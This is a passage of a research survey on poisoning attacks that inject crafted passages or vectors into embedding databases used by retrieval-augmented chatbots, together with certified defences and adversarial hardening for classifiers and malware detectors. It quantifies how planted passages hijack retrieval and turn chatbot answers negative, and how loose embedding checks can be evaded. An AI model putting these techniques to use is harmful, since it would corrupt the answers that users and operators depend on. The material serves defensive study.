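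In the comparison that matters most for the realism dispute, Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted the ideal vectors directly, as if an attacker could inject them, and compared the result with that of real text. On topic-based questions, the text achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model. The gap between injected features and real inputs is therefore fairly narrow here, though it was wide for photographs. The attacker's task is also easier, because the passage only has to be closer to the question than competing passages are, without matching a vector exactly. And the attacker can add whatever gibberish works, whereas Lu and colleagues' poisoned photographs had to look normal.

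The gibberish also allowed filters that look for unnatural text to catch the standard version, although Ben-Tov and Sharif got past them with shorter or more fluent additions and kept most of the attack's success. An attacker who injects vectors avoids this problem because the accompanying text can be ordinary.

They also tried the attack on OpenWebUI, a chat application that people can run on their own documents. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted 10 passages they had made earlier for a different collection. The application split the books into chunks in its usual way, which altered some of the passages. A malicious passage still appeared among the top three results for 65 percent of questions, and 35 percent of the chatbot's answers turned negative about Harry Potter.

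*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a simpler, earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which can get a passage retrieved by starting it with the target question. Five passages per question were enough for high success rates on several benchmarks.

The figures for GASLITE and the Black-Hole attack are hard to compare directly, because a single malicious result counts as success for GASLITE, while Li and colleagues tried to fill the whole top 10. But a few passages of text can work well for an attacker targeting a particular topic, and anyone who can edit a wiki or post in a forum may be able to get them into a database. Injected vectors are mainly useful to an attacker who wants to disrupt answers on every subject or hide the attack behind ordinary-looking text.

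### Defences inside the database

Li and colleagues first tried three existing methods of reducing hubness, with Contriever embeddings and three datasets. These methods transform the embeddings so that central vectors lose their advantage. Recall is the share of the correct top-10 results that the search still finds.

| Method | Malicious share of top 10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
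| Centring and rescaling (CL2) | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalisation preserves search quality but doesn't stop the attack, and noHub makes the search nearly useless. Centring and rescaling stops most of the attack but loses at least 23 percent of the correct results, which few operators would accept in routine use.

They then designed a filter to detect hubs. It takes a small sample of stored vectors as probes, finds the nearest neighbours of each, and counts how often every vector comes up. It removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median nonzero count. Against an attacker with a full export, the filter cut the malicious share of the top 10 to between 1.5 and 7.1 percent while recall stayed above 94 percent. With fast approximate search, the probes took seconds.

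The filter did badly against the surrogate attack, reducing the malicious share on HotpotQA only from 93.4 to 91.9 percent. The probes were documents, while the surrogate attack plants its vectors among questions, so the probes rarely found them. SeCon-RAG, another filter that looks for vectors too close to cluster centres, flagged 98.3 percent of the malicious vectors from the full-export attack but only 13.5 percent of those from the surrogate attack. Using real questions from an operator's log as probes seems promising, but Li and colleagues tested only probes from the database.

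### Would recomputing the embeddings expose the mismatch?

Anyone with the text and the embedding model can recalculate a stored vector and see whether it matches, which can expose planted vectors but not poisoned text. A Black-Hole entry pairs a vector at the middle of a cluster with text that the attacker chose for other reasons, so the stored vector should usually be far from the recalculated one.

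But honest vectors don't match exactly either. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied how much an attacker can exploit this. They work for a company that sells software in this area. They considered a small offline device that receives its knowledge in packages of text and ready-made embeddings. The publisher signs each package, but a signature proves only who sent it, not that the vectors belong to the texts.

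Suppose the right passage is at an angle of 30 degrees to a question and the closest rival is at 33. If the device accepts any vector within 2 degrees of the recalculated one, the attacker can turn the rival to 31 degrees, and the right passage still ranks first. If the device accepts 5 degrees, the attacker can turn the rival to 28, and the rival ranks first. The attacker can therefore hijack only the questions for which the gap between the two angles, here 3 degrees, is smaller than the tolerance.

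Margins are small on real data. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2 degrees with one embedding model and 7.4 with another. A tolerance of 2.6 degrees left 25 percent of questions open to attack with the first model and 17 percent with the second. Recalculating at full precision on a different type of processor changed vectors by at most 0.04 degrees, so a strict check is possible. But many databases compress their vectors, and the check must then allow for compression error.

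| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5% |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.35–0.56° | 2–15% |
| 4-bit numbers | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | nearly 100% |
| One bit per dimension | 41–47° | 100% |

Product quantisation replaces each piece of a vector with the nearest entry in a list of standard pieces. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked a product-quantised database of 57,638 documents. All 60 of their altered vectors passed the check, and 25 percent of them ranked first for the intended question. Some Black-Hole vectors might also pass such a loose check if the attacker gave them text on the cluster's topic.

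The exposure figures are for an attacker who promotes whichever wrong passage is already closest, which may do little harm. Promoting a particular message is harder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote a note saying that the requested information was not available, and tried to get it into the top three results for 100 unrelated questions. With a tolerance of 2.6 degrees, they succeeded for 2 percent. With 25 degrees, the tolerance needed to accept vectors calculated with a cruder 8-bit version of the model, they succeeded for 94 percent. The share of questions the device answered correctly then fell from 75 to 39 percent.

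The simplest remedy, which needs no tolerance, is for the recipient to recalculate every embedding from its text and discard the supplied ones. Malicious text stays in the database, but with its true embedding, so searches return it only for questions it resembles. For compressed databases, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend calculating the compressed code from the text, comparing it with the stored one, and keeping the new code. The comparison also reveals tampering, which would go unnoticed if the codes were replaced without comparing them.

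Li and colleagues agree that re-embedding removes the planted vectors, but call the cost prohibitive. By their own figures, it does not seem prohibitive, at least for someone who does it once. They estimate that re-embedding 138 million short passages would cost $166 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and $1,079 with a better one, or about $1 to $8 per million passages. Those prices imply about 60 tokens per passage, so a million passages of 500 tokens would cost roughly $10 to $65. Embedding the 138 million passages on their own hardware took eight high-end processors more than 10 hours. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis re-embedded 57,638 documents with a small model on a laptop in under five minutes.

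Doing this for every entry in a database of billions would be a burden, and people download ready-made embeddings to avoid that work. But a buyer who only wants to know whether a dataset contains poisoned entries can check a random sample. If 1 percent of the entries are poisoned, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If 0.1 percent are poisoned, the same chance of finding one takes a sample of about 3,000. The check would take very little computation, but the buyer needs to know which model and settings the publisher used, and a few mismatches might be honest errors.

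*VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of how to hide stolen data in embeddings, surveyed the major vector databases and found that, by default, they don't appear to verify where stored embeddings came from or keep a tamper-evident record of later changes.

### Open databases

Unauthorised people have been able to write to real vector databases. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, can run without a login. In December 2025, the security company UpGuard reported that anonymous users can read and update a Chroma database that has no login and is exposed to the internet. UpGuard found that exposed Chroma databases were much rarer than exposed databases of older kinds, but were growing in number.

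ITPro's *Enterprises beware, your LLM servers could be exposing sensitive data* reports that a search found about 30 servers holding corporate or private data. Researchers judged some vulnerable to poisoning, including one with patient information for a medical chatbot, one with a company's questions and answers, and one with an estate agency's property data. An intruder could have changed or deleted the data through the ordinary interface, without exploiting any software flaw.

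These are mostly configuration failures. According to Orca Security's *Vector Database Security Risks*, every major vector database supports authentication, but the owner has to turn it on. The reports confirm that the write access the surrogate attack assumes exists in some deployments. They don't show that planting a vector would be an intruder's best option, since someone who can rewrite a medical chatbot's records can put false advice in them directly.

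### What the official guidance covers

In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gave embeddings their own entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry names data poisoning as one of five risks and says that the data can come from insiders or unverified providers, which would include a stranger's embedding dataset. Its example, however, is a résumé with hidden white text that tells the language model to recommend the candidate. This attack poisons the text, and the system computes the embedding itself. OWASP advises organisations to accept data only from trusted sources and to audit their knowledge bases regularly, but doesn't advise them to check that each vector matches its text.

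The 2026 edition keeps the category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the category fell from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged, and that OWASP checked the new ranking against 7,714 real incidents involving language models.

NIST uses broader categories. For generative AI, Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) lists them as supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, in which harmful instructions arrive in material the model reads. A poisoned embedding dataset fits best under supply-chain attacks, because it is a third-party component. If the planted text contains instructions, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection once the database returns that text.

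There appears to be no public record of a real attack that planted vectors in a database to steer its results. Li and colleagues cite none, and the exposure reports describe databases that an intruder could have altered but no case of anyone altering one in this way. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an operator who doesn't compare vectors with texts would probably blame the odd results on poor search.

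## What feature-level attacks tell a defender

One reason to study feature injection, even where nobody could carry it out, is that a defence which holds against an unrealistically powerful attacker should also hold against a weaker one. This reasoning is sound if a proof covers every possible attack, but much weaker if the defence has only been shown to withstand the attacks somebody tried.

### What a limit on features says about inputs

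Let R be the set of feature vectors that permitted inputs can produce, and let Z be any set that contains all of R. Write D(S) for the most damage an attacker can do by adding a fixed number of poisons from a set S. Every choice open to an attacker limited to R is also open to an attacker who can use Z, so

if R ⊆ Z, then D(R) ≤ D(Z)

If a defender can prove that D(Z) is at most 5 points of accuracy, no input-space attack with the same number of poisons can lower accuracy by more than 5 points. The defender doesn't need to know which vectors are realisable. This helps because nobody can list all the vectors a neural encoder can produce, but it is easy to describe a larger set that contains them, such as all vectors up to a certain length.

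In the earlier worked example, valid inputs gave features between 0 and 4, and the attacker had six poisons to add to 100 points in class A. Suppose the defender doesn't know the limit of 4 but rejects any value below 0 or above 10. Six poisons at 10 move the mean of class A to 160 / 106, about 1.51, and every ordinary point is still nearest to its own class's mean. Six poisons from real inputs must therefore fail too. If the defender accepts values up to 60, six poisons at 54 halve the accuracy, but that doesn't show whether an attacker who can only submit real inputs could succeed.

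A defender usually learns even less from an experiment than from D(Z), because a search for harmful features finds one attack and a better search might find a more damaging one. The accuracy that Lu and colleagues' classifier lost to injected features is therefore a lower bound on D(Z). It shows that a lot of damage is possible in feature space, but it doesn't prove an upper limit on the damage from other injected features or from photographs.

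### Proving an upper limit

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the loss that poisoning can cause for some simple classifiers. The defender first discards every training point outside a "feasible set" F, for example every point too far from the average of its class, and then trains on the rest.

Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. That total can't be higher than it would be for any other weights θ, including weights that somebody fixed in advance. Against fixed weights, the attacker can do no better than put every poison at the single point in F where θ has the highest loss. For any θ, the total loss divided by the number of clean points is therefore at most

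U(θ) = L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), taken over all points (x, y) in F

where L(θ) is the average loss on the clean data, ℓ is the loss on one point and ε is the poisoning fraction. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and never more than 1.5 anywhere in F. With 3 percent poisoning, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.065. Since losses are never negative, the trained classifier's loss on the clean data alone must also be within the limit.

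Each θ gives a valid limit, so the method searches for the θ that gives the lowest one. It repeatedly finds the worst point in F and adjusts θ to reduce the loss there. Together, these worst points form an actual attack, and the researchers can compare its damage with the limit. If the loss is convex and the poisons can't change F, the gap between the attack's damage and the limit shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

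The result is a limit on training loss. To extend it to test data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the classifier does about as well there as on training data, and that discarding outliers from the clean data hardly changes the classifier.

They tested the method on handwritten digits (1 against 7) and on photographs of dogs and fish. For the photographs, the classifier trained on 2,048 features from a pre-trained Inception-v3 network, so the certificate applied to a head on a frozen encoder. They gave the defender the true average of each class. With 30 percent poisoning, they certified that the error rate could not exceed 7 percent for digits and 10 percent for dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error rate above 4 percent. The calculation allowed the attacker to use any vector in F, whether or not a photograph could produce it, so the limit also covers attackers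 who can only submit photographs.

The limit applies to average error, so a targeted attack can succeed without exceeding it. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a very similar dog-and-fish classifier barely changed overall accuracy, and a certificate that average error will stay below 10 percent doesn't rule out an attack like that.

A real defender also has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues denied the defender the true averages, an attacker with 30 percent poisoning could shift the estimated averages, and therefore the feasible set. This raised the error rate to 40 percent for digits and 22 percent for dogs and fish. At 5 percent poisoning or less, they could still certify both classifiers as resilient.

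Including vectors that no input can produce keeps the limit valid but can make it too pessimistic. Steinhardt and colleagues ran into this with IMDB reviews, which they represented by the words they contained. To make the calculation manageable, they let the attacker use fractional values, as if a review could contain the word "excellent" 0.4 times. They then rounded the poisons to whole numbers so that somebody could write them out as text. At 3 percent poisoning, this attack raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent, but the certified limit on the loss was much higher than the loss the attack caused. A defender can't tell from such a gap whether a stronger attack exists or the limit is too pessimistic.

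### Filters that had only faced careless attackers

Without a certificate, a defender has to rely on how well a defence did in tests, which can be misleading. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examined five common ways of filtering out suspicious training points. None of the existing attacks it tested could get past the filters, but three new attacks designed to evade them all did. With 3 percent poisoning, the error rate rose from 3 to 24 percent on a collection of spam emails and from 12 to 29 percent on the IMDB reviews.

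One of the filters removes any point far from its nearest neighbours, so the attacker puts many poisons in almost the same place, where they become one another's neighbours. Other filters measure distance from the class average, which a few poisons can't move much, so the attacker searches for the most harmful points that those filters will accept. Koh and colleagues proved that poisons in just two places can do as much harm to a two-class linear classifier as more widely spread poisons. One of their attacks starts by choosing bad weights, as gradient canceling does.

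These experiments make the strong assumption that the attacker can see both the clean training data and the test data. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about methods for detecting suspicious feature vectors, such as Zhao and colleagues' size score for embeddings.

### Certificates from 2025

Researchers have since extended certificates to more kinds of attackers and models. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who choose new poisons while the model is learning. It calculates certificates for classifiers trained on features from ResNet-18, a pre-trained image network, and BERT, a language model. For images, it keeps only the 30 directions in which the features vary most and scales every vector to a length of at most 1, which bounds the set of possible features. The certificate would cover a system that accepts vectors from outside only if the system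 enforced the same limit on every vector it received.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies individual predictions, which is closer to what a defender needs against targeted attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right and would provably still get right after any poisoning up to a given size. At a poisoning size of 3, the method had a certified accuracy of 96 percent on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, and 92 percent on the larger Tiered-ImageNet. One version also covers an attacker who tries to spoil as many predictions as possible with one limited set of poisons.

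Guarantees against larger changes can weaken quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) fine-tuned a classifier for medical images in batches of 6,000. Once an attacker could change about 500 images by slightly more than 0.02 per input value, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. When the attacker could only change labels, this took at least 600 images. At these points the method could no longer rule out an attack that does this much damage, which doesn't show that anyone has found one. The figures also concern changes to images, since the paper appears to use "feature" to mean the input itself.

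### Training on attacks that nobody could carry out

Defenders can also use unrealistic attacks to harden a model, by generating attacked feature vectors, labeling them correctly, and retraining the model on them. The experiments on this kind of hardening all concern evasion attacks, which happen after training, so they apply to poisoning only by analogy.

Feature-level attacks are attractive because they are fast. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), producing one realistic piece of disguised Windows malware took 45.3 seconds on average, because each candidate had to run in a sandbox. Changing the feature vector directly took 0.002 seconds.

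The set-inclusion argument also applies, as Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out for Android malware in *PAD*. A detector that withstands the worst attack when the side effects of changing a real app are ignored will also withstand the worst attack when they are included. But the argument holds only if training finds the worst attack, or something close to it, and if the set of attacks used in training includes the realistic ones.

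Several groups have tested whether hardening of this kind works in practice. They hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this for film reviews, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied detectors of malicious PDFs. Its main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files and checks in a sandbox that the result is still malicious. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) tested Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, on apps that hide their permission requests. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) used a type of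 model, found in a commercial antivirus product, that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox.

The table shows the percentage of attacked examples that each model still classified correctly.

| Study | Model | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | SL2013 (PDF structure) | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Tong and colleagues | Hidost (PDF structure) | 2 | 70 | 98 |
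| Tong and colleagues | PDFRate-R (PDF content) | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |
| Berger and colleagues | Drebin (Android) | 42 | 53–55 | 88 |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Antivirus model | 26.2 | 27.8 | 100 |

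Hardening with unrealistic attacks worked as well as hardening with realistic ones for botnet traffic and PDFRate-R, helped somewhat in four other cases, and did almost nothing for Windows malware and the antivirus model. When Berger and colleagues repeated their test on a neural-network version of Drebin, one kind of feature-level hardening lowered the model's score from 61 to 50 percent.

The film reviews differ slightly because the unrealistic attack changed letters in real words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", instead of changing features. The botnet result is less conclusive than it looks because the "realistic" attack altered feature vectors within the limits of real traffic, and nobody sent the resulting traffic over a network.

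### Why it worked for some detectors

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the examples. For botnets, both moved them in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. On the dataset they examined most closely, both also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For Windows malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved examples much further. It moved them an average of about 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified benign program, compared with about 0.02 times for the unrealistic attacks. The attacks used in training covered a small region, and the realistic ones mostly fell outside it, so the set-inclusion argument didn't apply.

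When Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000, the malware detector's score stayed the same. Hardening on one of their feature-level attacks didn't help either, even though the attack obeyed all the rules they had identified for valid Windows programs. A vector can satisfy every rule a researcher has written down and still be unlike anything a real attacker would produce.

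Tong and colleagues had more success with a simple restriction. They identified 8 "conserved" features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961. An attacker can't change these features without breaking the malicious part of the file. When the researchers repeated the feature-level hardening without letting the simulated attacker change the conserved features, SL2013's score rose from 62 to 87 percent and Hidost's from 70 to 100 percent.

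Tsingenopoulos and colleagues went further and allowed only changes that a working program could make. Their simulated attacker could add entries to a sandbox report or replace most kinds of entry, but not remove any. They still edited the reports rather than the programs. They estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They argue that this favours defenders, because an attacker has to build a working program while a defender needs only the features such a program would have.

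Their perfect score is partly due to how they tested the model. They trained a new simulated attacker to look for remaining weaknesses, but it could make only the kinds of changes the model had seen in training. An attacker who found another way to alter a program's behaviour might do better.

### The contrary evidence

Li, Cui and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments on a reduced set of Android features, accounting for side effects did not notably weaken the attacks. They therefore ignored side effects when hardening their detector, then tested it on real modified apps. The detector was effective against two gradient-based attacks, and it performed about as well as Microsoft's scanner and better than some other commercial scanners.

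This result probably differs from the malware result of Dyrmishi and colleagues because of what the training covered. Li, Cui and colleagues set no limit on how many permitted features the simulated attacker could change, so the training was more likely to cover large, realistic changes. They also left out features that are especially easy to manipulate. However, some of the apps in the real test no longer worked after modification. Of 100 apps from one dataset, 80 passed an automated check before modification and 65 to 68 passed afterwards.

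The hardened detector was also weak against a mimicry attack, which makes malware look like a benign app, tries this with 30 different benign apps, and keeps the best result. In feature space, the detector caught only 74.27 percent of these attacks on one dataset and 53.68 percent on the other, and it also did poorly against them in real apps. Training had evidently found strong attacks but not the worst ones, which shows the limits of the set-inclusion argument.

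A detector hardened on a realistic attack may learn to resist only that attack. Tong and colleagues took detectors hardened on EvadeML and tested them against a different attack, MalGAN, which adds features found in benign files. In most cases, the detectors caught none of the disguised files. Detectors hardened in feature space, with the conserved features protected, caught all of them. MalGAN's examples were feature vectors too, but Tong and colleagues consider them realistic because adding the corresponding objects to a PDF is easy. Hardening on an unrealistic attack can therefore prepare a detector for a wider range of threats, as long as the attack leaves unchanged the few features that a real attacker can't change.

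Poisoning has no exact counterpart to these experiments, because a poisoner corrupts the training data that hardening relies on. The closest evidence is the test of Sever on poisoned photographs. Sever nearly eliminated the damage from images with impossible pixel values but barely affected feature-matching attacks that used normal-looking images. A defender who had tested Sever only on the unrealistic attack would have greatly overestimated it.

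### Deciding what to defend against first

A company can't defend against everything, so it also matters which attacks are likely. Surveys of people who work with AI suggest that few companies give outsiders the access that attack research assumes. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggests that limited access to models may justify the low to medium concern about attacks on AI that earlier surveys found among practitioners.

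Low concern alone isn't good evidence of low risk, though. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) described specific attacks to practitioners and asked whether each was relevant to their work, and why. The answer categories included "Other threat more likely", which is a considered judgement about risk. They also included not understanding the scenario, confusing one kind of attack with another, and regarding security as somebody else's responsibility. People whose answers fell into these last three categories may have been exposed without knowing it.

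A survey also describes the systems that companies had when they answered it, and access can change without anyone treating it as a security decision. A company that computes its own embeddings is safe from outsiders who inject vectors. If it switches to a ready-made embedding dataset to save time, strangers can choose its feature vectors, and a previously unrealistic attack becomes possible without any new technique.

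This is a good reason to study some attacks before anyone can use them. It is most convincing when somebody can name the change that would give an attacker access, such as a new data supplier, a partner in joint training or a database left open to the internet. It is much less convincing for attacks that require write access to a company's internal training pipeline.
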